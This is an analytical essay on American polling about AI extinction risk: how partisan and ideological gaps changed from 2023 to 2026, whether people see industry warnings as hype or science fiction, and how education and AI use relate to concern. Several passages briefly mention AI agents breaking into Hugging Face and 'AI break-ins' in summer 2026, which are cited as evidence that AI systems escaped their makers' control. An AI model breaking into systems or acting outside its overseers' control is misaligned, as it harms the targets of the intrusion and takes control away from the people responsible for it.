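Journalists presented the AIPI poll as a rare case of agreement between the parties. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* cited the 75% and 78% who saw a threat to human existence. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, also spoke of a "broad consensus", but he meant agreement that policymakers should decide what path AI development takes.

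The polls support the newspaper's claim better than Colson's. The table compares each gap between the parties with its approximate margin of error, assuming that a third of AIPI's respondents belonged to each party.

| Poll, 2023 | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, April | Very or somewhat concerned about an existential threat | 66% | 65% | +1 | 5 points |
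| YouGov, June | Agree with the CAIS statement | 55% | 54% | +1 | 7 points |
| AIPI, July | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 | 7 points |
| YouGov, June | AI's effect on society is negative | 29% | 40% | −11 | 6 points |
| YouGov, June | Support a six-month pause | 53% | 63% | −10 | 7 points |
| Pew Research Center, summer | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 | Under 5 points |

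All three gaps on extinction are well within their margins of error. Their average, with more weight given to the more precise polls, is almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 3.5 points. The questions differ too much for the average to be a proper estimate of a single quantity, but it makes a large partisan divide over extinction in 2023 very unlikely. YouGov's poll of 20,810 people is further evidence against one.

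On every question in the lower half of the table, Republicans took the more cautious position, by a margin larger than chance would explain. For example, 70% of Trump voters supported a pause in AI development, compared with 57% of Biden voters. In April, Rethink Priorities found no party difference over a pause after telling respondents that technology leaders disagreed about it. Republicans were therefore at least as willing as Democrats to pause AI development.

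Democrats were more likely than Republicans or independents to support federal regulation of AI. In the same April survey, Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. It estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may have pictured the pause as one companies would impose on themselves, which would explain why support for the agency differed by party but support for the pause did not.

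AIPI's July poll found a similar pattern. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure, a ratio of four to one in favour. Among Republicans, according to AIPI, the ratio was only two to one. If 30% of Republicans were also unsure, about 47% would have been in favour and 23% against.

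Supporters of AI regulation outnumbered opponents in both parties. In that sense AI Impacts was right to conclude that support was similar, but Democratic support was stronger. Among local officials, Democrats also backed regulation more consistently, though Republican support rose towards a majority between 2022 and 2023.

Democrats and Republicans did agree about extinction from AI, but few people had yet thought much about AI's risks or had to argue about them. According to AI Impacts, less than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue. In YouGov's June poll, about a quarter of each party had no opinion on the CAIS statement.

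Party differences over more familiar uses of AI had appeared years earlier. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reported that 82% of 2,000 adults surveyed in June 2018 thought AI or robots needed careful management. The main differences it reported were by age and technical training. But it also cited a 2019 Pew survey in which Democrats were much more opposed than Republicans to police use of facial recognition, and noted that several heavily Democratic cities and states had adopted or proposed moratoriums on it.

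## How has the partisan gap changed since 2024?

Since 2024 Democrats and liberals have become more worried about AI, while Republicans and conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, or slightly less. Republicans used to be more wary of AI in general than Democrats, but by 2025 they no longer were. The two parties were still close in their views on extinction in the spring of 2026, but by September liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned about it.

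### AI and the end of the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about AI ending the human race since April 2023, so its polls are the best guide to the trend. Concern fell at first, from 46% in the first poll to 36% in December 2024. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, it was 49%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. That figure is rough because only about 130 of the 1,110 respondents claimed that much knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that concern came mainly from people who knew little about AI.

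Concern then rose again, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% by early April 2026, almost back to where it began. The table compares the answers by group in YouGov's polls from March 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and 31 March to 2 April 2026 (*AI*, 2026).

| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | March 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
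| All adult citizens | 37% | 45% | +8 |
| Democrats | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Independents | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% | +13 |
| Harris voters | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Trump voters | 38% | 47% | +9 |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, and by more than chance would explain in each. The partisan gap was 3 points in 2025 and 4 points in 2026, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The margin of error on the 2026 gap is about 10 points, so the true gap that spring could have been anywhere from Republicans being 6 points more concerned to Democrats being 14 points more concerned. This margin is based on 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, with a design effect of 1 + 0.809² ≈ 1.65 because the respondents' weights averaged one with a standard deviation of 0.809.

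Republicans also became less dismissive. In March 2025, 29% of them were "not at all concerned", compared with 16% of Democrats, a difference too large to be chance. A year later, with a Republican president still in office, the figures were 17% for Republicans and 12% for Democrats.

Independents' views haven't changed since 2024. In 2026, 22% of them were unsure, compared with 12% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans. People who don't identify with a party tend to follow public affairs less closely, so many independents may have missed the news that alarmed Democrats and Republicans.

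The results by ideology look very different. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the September poll was about as large as YouGov's other recent polls on AI, the margin of error on the gap is also around 10 points. The 17-point gap would then be clearly real, although its size is uncertain.

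Democrats and Republicans differed by 4 points in April, and liberals and conservatives differed by 17 in September. Opinion may have divided over the summer of the AI break-ins, or the ideological gap may already have existed in April without showing up in the party figures, because many Democrats call themselves moderate. If half of Democrats were liberals with 61% concerned, and the other half were moderates and conservatives with 43% concerned, the party's total would be the 52% that YouGov found. Both explanations could be partly right. Politico's September poll gives some support to a change over the summer, because it found a 10-point gap between Harris and Trump voters where YouGov had found 5 points in April. But the comparison is weak because Politico asked a different question.

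### AI in general

Democrats have also become more pessimistic about AI's broader effects. YouGov asked in June 2023 whether AI's effect on society would be positive or negative, and asked nearly the same question in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center repeated its question about AI in daily life.

| Answer counted | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
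| AI's effect on society is negative (YouGov) | June 2023 | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| | March 2025 | 41% | 39% | +2 |
| | Spring 2026 | 51% | 41% | +10 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |

On YouGov's question, the Republican figure stayed within 2 points for three years while the Democratic figure rose by 22. The 10-point gap in 2026 is borderline significant on its own, since its margin of error is about 10 points. The gap's 21-point swing since 2023 is well beyond what chance would explain.

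In Pew's summer 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Two years earlier, the Republican share had been 13 points higher than the Democratic share. Republican concern then fell by 9 points while Democratic concern rose by 5. People often cite the 2025 result as evidence that AI isn't a partisan issue, but Pew conducted that survey near the point where the two trends crossed.

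The Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and 52% were in June 2026. Pew groups people who lean toward a party with that party's members, so nearly every respondent counts as a Democrat or a Republican. If Democrats became much more concerned during that year, Republicans must have become less concerned.

Part of the change in Democratic opinion looks like lost enthusiasm. YouGov let people choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Democrats who chose "excited" fell from 23% to 16%, and the share who chose "impressed" fell from 31% to 24%. Among Republicans, both shares rose by a point. Either Democratic decline could just about be chance, but they fit the idea that hope balanced many Democrats' fears in 2023, and fewer of them seem to have such hopes now.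 The share who chose "scared" also rose by 7 points in both parties, to 31% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans.

### Polls from 2026

Three polls in 2026 found Democrats or Harris voters more worried than Republicans or Trump voters, by 9, 10 and 24 points. Differences in their questions explain much of that range.

In a YouGov poll of 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. The margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so the 9-point gap is probably real. But the question didn't name AI, and respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or of the industries that cause climate change. In the same survey, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment. When YouGov named AI a month later,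 concern was higher in both parties and the gap was smaller. The February poll is therefore weak evidence of a partisan divide over AI.

In Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults, Landymore reports, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If each candidate's voters made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is 6 or 7 points. Among all adults, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and this group was split evenly between Harris and Trump voters. The parties therefore differ mainly in how many people see a moderate risk, and any theory that treats fear of AI as a Democratic trait has to explain the even split among people who are almost certain.

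The largest gap appears in a YouGov poll conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The poll took place within about a week of President Trump dismissing calls for a slowdown.

The question behind this 24-point gap covers every risk of AI, including job losses, fraud and surveillance, so the gap doesn't measure the difference in fear of extinction alone. The published figures also count only the most serious answer, which can make the parties look further apart. In YouGov's spring poll, 59% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI replacing human jobs, a gap of 17 points. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 81% and 79%, a gap of 2 points. The same change shrinks the gap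 on AI creating harmful weapons from 10 points to 6.

The partisan gap on that poll's extinction question was 3 points for "very concerned" and 4 points for both answers together, so it barely depended on how strongly people answered. Strong answers about AI's risks in general seem to reflect other worries, such as jobs, that Democrats feel more strongly about.

A question can also be worded so that Republicans appear more worried. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 people to choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Among Republicans, 18% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 12% of Democrats. Democrats used many of their choices on climate change (56%, against 12% of Republicans) and pandemics (35% against 19%). Rethink Priorities had found the same pattern in 2023, when it allowed only one choice. The 6-point Republican lead in the YouGov poll is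 within the margin of error of about 7 points, and it reflects views on climate change more than views on AI.

Two polls from the autumn show that worry is widespread in both parties, though stronger in one. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents said they were concerned about human survival. They probably included a majority of Republicans, because otherwise more than 80% of everyone else would have had to be concerned. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll held that view, and AP-NORC found that majorities in both parties did. This is only indirect evidence about extinction, because people may think AI is moving too fast for other reasons, such as the threat to their jobs.

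### Surveys that found no divide

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that AI is not a polarised issue. Its questions were about the use of AI in science and technology. About 70% of respondents agreed that this would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Respondents could agree with either statement without expecting a catastrophe. The parties could also agree with the second statement for different reasons, since it may appeal to religious conservatives as much as to liberals who worry about unaccountable companies.

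Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, surveyed Americans in the same month about 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall level of concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The longer technical report by Travis M. covers each concern separately, but the finding of no significant effect applies to the overall score, which averages all 16. Opposite differences can partly cancel out in that average, for example if liberals worry more about discrimination and conservatives worry more about something else.

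Clearer Thinking also found that its demographic model explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Spirituality and being a woman were the only traits that predicted concern to any noticeable degree, and both effects were modest. This sounds as if it rules out a large political divide, but it doesn't. Suppose there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned, as in YouGov's September poll. Overall, 52.5% are concerned, and each group is 8.5 points from that average. The share of the variation that ideology explains is then:

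0.085² / (0.525 × 0.475) ≈ 0.03, or 3%

People differ so much within each ideological group that knowing someone's ideology would barely help predict whether they were concerned. A 17-point gap between the groups would still matter a great deal to a politician counting votes.

A model that controls for spirituality compares conservatives with equally spiritual liberals. Conservatives are more religious on average, so the raw difference between the two groups could be larger or smaller than the model's estimate.

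Timing probably explains more of the conflict than these technical points do. Wisconsin and Clearer Thinking both collected their data in October 2025. YouGov's extinction question would probably have shown a small gap then too, since it showed a gap of 3 points in March 2025 and 4 points the following spring. The AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026 found a gap of only 5 points on whether there was a serious risk of losing control of AI. The large gaps all come either from September 2026, after the AI break-ins and Amodei's call for a slowdown, or from questions about AI in general. The earlier findings of agreement may have been right at the time but out of date a year later.

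The parties do differ on regulation, and that gap predates 2024. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Few in either party thought it had done too much (8% and 9%), but 31% of Republicans thought the amount of regulation was about right, compared with 12% of Democrats. Democrats were already more supportive of a federal AI agency in 2023, under a Democratic president, so views of the Trump administration can't fully explain the gap on regulation.

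### Why liberals became more worried

It is implausible that the rise in concern among liberals came mainly from a change in who calls themselves liberal, because political labels seldom change enough in three years. In 2023, 42 of every 100 liberals were concerned about extinction and 58 were not. For departures alone to raise the share to 61%, about 31 of the 58 unconcerned liberals would have had to drop the label while all 42 concerned ones kept it. For arrivals alone to do so, about 49 newcomers, all of them concerned, would have had to join the original 100.

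Past votes are a better test because nobody can change a vote from November 2024. Concern about extinction rose from 40% to 52% among Harris voters between March 2025 and spring 2026. They were broadly the same kind of people at both dates, so at least some must have changed their minds. Some liberals may still have joined or left the group during the summer of 2026, but that could explain only a small part of the rise.

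Age and education don't explain the liberal lead either. Liberals are younger than conservatives on average, and in YouGov's smaller poll of April 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. By spring 2026 that difference had vanished, with 43% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest concerned. Liberals are also more likely to have a degree, but YouGov found that 43% of graduates were concerned, compared with 46% of people without a degree. The gap was wider among those who gave an opinion, at 47% and 59%, because people without a degree were more than twice as likely to be unsure. Morning Consult's question showed almost no difference by education in 2023.

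News about AI is a more promising explanation, at least for the period up to spring 2026. Alarming events should raise concern in both parties, and concern did rise in both, by 14 and 13 points. Other worries grew too. The share of Americans who were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making rose from 47% to 57% in that year, which is more than chance would explain. The share very concerned about AI worsening mental health problems rose from 33% to 43%, and in the meantime families had sued OpenAI over the suicides of ChatGPT users. Strong concern about mental health rose by 14 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats, so Republicans were clearly still open to bad news about AI.

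The break-ins of summer 2026 were the most dramatic evidence yet that AI systems could escape control, and people of every ideology could read about them. Yet conservatives were no more concerned in September than in 2023, and probably no more than Republicans had been in April. Events alone therefore can't explain the gap in September. Either the news reached liberals and conservatives in different forms, or they interpreted it differently.

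Trump's presidency may be one reason Democrats have become more worried about AI, since supporters of the party out of power often become gloomier about national problems. Trump also aligned himself with AI companies from the start of his term. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, he stood beside Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. This gave Democrats who had seen AI as politically neutral a reason to associate it with Republicans. Democrats also had less confidence than Republicans in the institutions that would have to manage the danger. In early 2026, YouGov found that 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, while 77% and 47% trusted the military to do so. Republicans who trust the government to deal with AI may be less alarmed by news of a break-in.

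The timing supports this explanation for attitudes to AI in general. In June 2023, about a third of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and YouGov still found 34% in December 2024. The figure rose to 40% by March 2025 and 47% by June. Republicans were about as negative in March 2025 as in 2023, so much of the Democratic increase probably came after the election, unless Democrats had already become more negative by December 2024 and a temporary decline among Republicans offset the change.

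The timing fits less well for extinction. Concern was 36% in the month after the election and 37% in March 2025, six weeks into Trump's term, when Democrats were no more worried than independents. When concern did rise, it rose among Republicans too. If the presidency matters here, it probably shapes how people respond to later events. After alarming news, Republicans had a reason to believe official reassurance that Democrats lacked.

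Some Democrats may also have lost trust in the AI companies. This could explain their pessimism about AI in general, but it could either raise or lower their belief in extinction. Someone who distrusts Altman may fear what OpenAI will build, or may dismiss its warnings as advertising. The limited evidence doesn't suggest a surge of hostility to the industry before the summer of 2026. In both March 2025 and spring 2026, 74% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies, while concern about extinction rose by 8 points over the same period. These figures are national, so a fall in concern about the companies' power among Republicans could have offset a rise among Democrats.

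The polls can't separate distrust of the companies from distrust of the president, because the same people tend to hold both attitudes and had reason to feel both more strongly after January 2025. A pollster could learn more by asking the same people several times about their trust in the companies, their trust in the government and their fear of extinction. If people who lost trust in the companies became more afraid even when their view of the government hadn't changed, that would suggest that distrust of the companies was raising their fear. A change of president would provide another test. If Democrats became less worried and Republicans more worried under a Democratic administration that was equally friendly to AI companies, most of the gap would turn out to depend on who was in power.

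## Who thinks the warnings are hype or science fiction?

About a quarter of Americans think AI leaders talk about human extinction to market their products, and about half think the leaders believe what they say. Slightly fewer than a quarter see little or no danger. Graduates are about as likely as non-graduates to worry about AI catastrophe, though in one recent poll a larger share of graduates said outright that extinction from AI did not concern them.

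People can dismiss a warning because of who gives it or because of what it predicts. Those who call the warnings hype think companies warn of catastrophe to make their products look powerful. Those who call them science fiction think the scenario is fictional or too remote to take seriously, whatever the speaker's motive. People often hold both views, but some hold only one. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, has called the extinction scenario absurd while treating both men as sincere. Someone else might think Altman's warnings are advertising and still fear what OpenAI will build.

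### The argument that the warnings are marketing

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that the warnings are hype. They say that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse are promoting the same idea, that AI is about to become powerful enough to remake the world. On this view, a warning of extinction works as an advertisement. Customers who hear that a model might outwit humanity will readily believe that it can handle routine work such as processing invoices, and investors may conclude that the company with the most frightening model is ahead. An executive who sounds afraid of his own product seems to be speaking against his interests, so people are more inclined to believe him than one who openly boasts about it.

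Critics of the industry can also end up helping it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into fears. For example, a professor who warns that a chatbot will soon control voters endorses the company's claims about what the chatbot can do.

In an early example, OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might misuse it. The announcement drew far more press coverage than a routine release would have. OpenAI published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company may have been cautious or may have wanted attention, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

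Bender and Hanna also argue that talk of a future machine that kills everyone draws attention away from what companies are doing now, such as using artists' work without permission, relying on poorly paid workers to label data, and selling software that makes bad decisions about welfare or policing. They say it also makes the machine seem responsible for any harm, when people chose to build and sell it.

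The weakest part of their argument today is their claim about what the technology can do. Bender and Hanna hold that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that readers imagine a mind behind the text. If so, executives who fear such a system are exaggerating. But AI has advanced a long way since they wrote. Kestin and Soares cite systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade before forecasters had expected, and others that have made new contributions to theoretical physics. OpenAI's agents were also able to break into Hugging Face, whether or not they understood what they were doing. None of this refutes the claim about motives, because a company can also advertise abilities its systems really have.

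### Replies to the marketing argument

The most common reply is that scientists with nothing to sell give the same warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio is a university professor, and the first letter he signed asked the companies to stop. The worry is also much older than the companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as nearly as old as the field of AI and cite a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good about the first "ultraintelligent machine".

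This reply convincingly answers the claim that marketing departments invented the danger, but it is less convincing as a defence of the executives, since a company can repeat a scientist's honest warning for commercial reasons. Evidence about what the executives and their staff believe has to come from people who know them. Landymore reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Coxon was attacking his former employers, so he had little reason to help them advertise, but this is one man's description of his colleagues.

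Another reply is that the warnings are bad for business. A company that says its product might kill people invites regulation and gives anyone who later sues it evidence that it foresaw the harm. The political damage was visible by October 2026, when Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described AI leaders as a growing political liability in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. The message in the headline was to shut up. A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to stop giving the warnings.

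This reply fits the warnings of 2026 better than those of 2023. Signing the CAIS statement in 2023 committed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to nothing. In September 2026, Amodei promised to open Anthropic to outside evaluators, which would burden the company and could embarrass it. A critic could still answer that a reputation for safety attracts business customers, or that the companies expect to benefit from the rules they ask for.

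People's motives for warning about AI don't settle whether it is dangerous, because a salesman may exaggerate a real danger and an honest scientist may warn of one that doesn't exist. The argument that the warnings are marketing is a reason to discount what executives say, but people who do so still have to judge the scientists' arguments and the record of what AI systems have done.

### The argument that the scenario is science fiction

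People can dismiss the warnings as science fiction without questioning anyone's motives. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that people can't usefully prepare for a problem so far away. Others complain that the story comes from films, and that the people who tell it don't explain how a clever program would lead to the death of everyone on Earth. The CAIS statement is open to this last complaint because it contains no such explanation.

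The warnings' resemblance to films is weak evidence that they are fiction, because film-makers also borrow from scientists. Good, who wrote the 1965 paper, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The missing steps are a better objection. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to defeat many opponents. It would also destroy its own means of survival unless it could already run power stations and chip factories without human workers. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can act outside their makers' control, but they don't show that a system could overcome these obstacles.

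AI researchers mostly treat extinction as unlikely but possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Kestin and Soares, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. Some of those who gave 5% or less may well regard the scenario as science fiction, but a typical researcher, who gives it a one in twenty chance, does not.

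### How many people hold each view

The Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026 measured most directly whether people see the warnings as hype. About half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, 26% thought the warnings were marketing, and roughly a quarter chose neither. Landymore calls the marketing answer "a marketing stunt", while The Express Tribune describes it more neutrally as marketing meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. The difference could matter, because a person who suspects some salesmanship might accept the milder description and reject the harsher one.

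The poll took place the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk backed him. People may have been thinking of those statements, which asked the companies to give something up. They might have been more cynical if the poll had followed a product launch.

Neither account breaks this answer down by party, vote or education. A national figure of 26% could hide a large difference, for example 20% of Harris voters and 32% of Trump voters, or the reverse. Trump voters are less concerned about extinction, but that doesn't show which group is more suspicious of the companies. A Trump voter may think Amodei is sincere but mistaken, and a Harris voter may agree with his warning while thinking he has cynical motives for giving it.

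A good number of people evidently fear AI without trusting the leaders' sincerity. In the same poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. If about 50% thought the leaders were sincere, then at least about 13% of adults must have seen a moderate or greater risk without saying the leaders were sincere. The true share is probably larger, since some people who think the leaders are sincere must also think they are wrong.

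According to Landymore, 22% of people in the poll saw a very small risk or none, which is the poll's closest figure for how many consider the warnings science fiction. It probably overstates that share, because some people will take even a very small chance of extinction seriously. In a stricter test by YouGov in April 2023, 10% of adult citizens called it impossible for AI to end the human race.

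In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the CAIS statement to explain why. A little over a third said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. A little under a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought that AI wasn't a threat yet, that people would keep it under control, or that it was dangerous only if somebody misused it. About 26% of adults had disagreed with the statement, so roughly 6% of all adults disagreed because they rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The leading reasons concerned the danger and its urgency, not the signatories' motives. Respondents might have mentioned motives more often if the pollster had asked about them, or if the survey had followed another three years of company warnings.

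Very few voters mention science fiction unprompted. When Fox News asked voters to react to AI in their own words, 1% of answers were categorized as fears of science fiction. That figure doesn't show how many voters consider the warnings science fiction, and a voter who mentions *The Terminator* may be mocking the fear or sharing it.

### What people think the companies want

Americans are much more suspicious of AI companies in general than the 26% in Politico's poll suggests. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes.

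| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | White adults without a degree | White graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 71% | 77% | 80% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 79% | 72% | 76% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% | 64% | 75% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that the companies wanted power, by 8 points, which is a little larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. Still, three-quarters of Republicans thought so. Liberals were the most suspicious group, at 86%, compared with 75% of conservatives. Among all adults, 78% thought the companies wanted power and 71% thought they were trying to advance science and medicine, so at least 49% must have thought both.

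The question was about why companies promote AI, so the answers don't show why people think companies warn about it. Someone who believes the companies want power may conclude that their warnings are a way to get it. But the same belief can make a warning more alarming, because a company that puts power first will probably take risks with everyone else's safety.

Some people worry about AI because they distrust the companies building it. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* quotes a 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey who thought many AI companies were trying to do good but that "profit is their bottom line", so they might cut corners on safety. A 41-year-old Republican from Colorado complained that companies build AI because they can, without asking whether they should. A few quotations can't show how common this reasoning is. But because distrust of the companies can lead people to worry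 about AI, a pollster who wants to know how many people think the warnings are hype has to ask about the warnings themselves.

### Are graduates more likely to dismiss the danger?

The polls give only limited support to the idea that graduates are more sceptical because they have read more criticism of the industry, or less sceptical because they have read more of what the scientists say. The table compares people with and without a four-year degree. For the 2025 poll, it combines the pollster's narrower education groups. For YouGov, the last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

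| Question and poll | Group | Worried | Not worried | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, spring 2026) | Graduates | 43% | About 48% | About 8% |
| | No degree | 46% | About 32% | About 22% |
| Serious risk of losing control of AI (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Graduates | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| | No degree | 82% | 6% | 11% |
| Concerned about AI in general (Rasmussen and Heartland, spring 2025) | Graduates | 75% | 23% | 2% |
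| | No degree | 69% | 26% | 4% |

YouGov's result on extinction is the best evidence that graduates are more dismissive. Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to be concerned, but graduates were 16 points more likely to say they were not worried, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The pattern doesn't appear in Morning Consult's 2023 poll or in the AI Policy Institute's question about loss of control. Among voters who gave the institute an opinion, 92% of graduates and 93% of non-graduates agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should address it. The question's wording pushed respondents towards agreement, which could have hidden a real difference. Or graduates may find loss of control easier to believe in than extinction.

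The third poll, *Artificial Intelligence: 72% of Voters Are Concerned* (Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, 2025), is less relevant because it asked 1,067 likely voters only how concerned they were about AI. The 6-point education gap is barely larger than the margin of error for simple random samples, and weighting would widen that margin. The share who were "very concerned" was almost the same at every education level from a high-school diploma (33%) to a graduate degree (32%). Overall, 72% of voters were concerned, which is more than a reader might have expected from a poll sponsored by a free-market think tank like Heartland.

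Graduates and non-graduates differ more clearly over what to do. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safety measures, 13% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates chose the ban. Graduates were also more likely to support a bill requiring safety tests before release (80% against 66%). When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% of each group chose the ban. Graduates therefore seem to prefer targeted rules to a ban, and their low support for a ban in the first comparison isn't evidence that they think AI is harmless.

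None of the three polls published results for graduates and non-graduates within each party. One worry is that an education gap might really be a party gap, since graduates lean Democratic. The AI Policy Institute's figures allow a rough check. Among graduates, 38% were Democrats, compared with 34% of non-graduates. On loss of control, 87% of Democrats agreed, as did 82% of both Republicans and independents. If education had no effect of its own, the expected shares would be:

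Graduates: 0.38 × 87% + 0.62 × 82% ≈ 83.9%

Non-graduates: 0.34 × 87% + 0.66 × 82% ≈ 83.7%

Party would therefore explain only about 0.2 points of the 4-point education gap, which is within the margin of error. In YouGov's poll, Democrats were slightly more concerned about extinction than Republicans, so the larger number of Democrats among graduates should have made graduates a little more concerned, not less.

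Education may have opposite effects in the two parties. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that better-educated Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about climate change than less-educated ones did, but not about nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which were not partisan issues. If AI is following the same pattern as climate change, educated Republicans might already be more dismissive of the warnings than other Republicans, while educated Democrats are more worried than other Democrats. The two effects would largely cancel out in the figures for all graduates. A pollster would need a large sample to find out, because a typical poll of 1,000 people includes only about 100 Republican graduates.

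### Frequent users, students and researchers

In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were worried about AI causing human extinction, against 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race (70% and 69%), but people who never used AI were less concerned about some of the other threats on the list. Compared with Americans overall, frequent users were more likely to oppose a pause in AI development and at least as likely to support one. Few of them were unsure, so people who use AI often seem more likely to have an opinion.

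Age could explain much of why frequent AI users were more concerned than other people in 2023, because they were probably younger, and younger adults were then more concerned than older ones. The result is also compatible with the hype argument, since people who use AI tools are the companies' customers and probably hear more of their publicity. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that knowing the technology makes people take the danger more seriously. By spring 2026, concern no longer differed by age, so repeating the comparison now would better test whether using AI makes people more worried.

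Harvard students are an example of frequent users who were less convinced than the public. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024), almost 90% of 326 undergraduates used generative AI, but only 40% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority with the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war. Between 55% and 70% of the general public agreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 polls, depending on the pollster and the sample.

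Half of these students worried about AI's effect on their job prospects, and the same share worried that it would increase inequality. Among those who had taken a class on AI, around half expected it to exceed human abilities at almost all tasks within 30 years. Many of the students evidently believed in very capable AI but didn't give extinction the same priority as nuclear war. They may have thought the risk was small or, like many of Rethink Priorities' respondents, cared more about other problems. Nothing in the student survey suggests that they considered the warnings a sales pitch.

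Skeptics' age may matter more than their education. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement. Even at Harvard, responses depend heavily on who is asked. Kestin and Soares surveyed people attending a talk there in March 2026, and 93% of the 89 who completed both surveys agreed with the statement before the talk began. Most of them worked outside academia or were retired, and they had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between people affiliated with a university and the rest, but with only 25 people in the first group, they could have missed a fairly large one.

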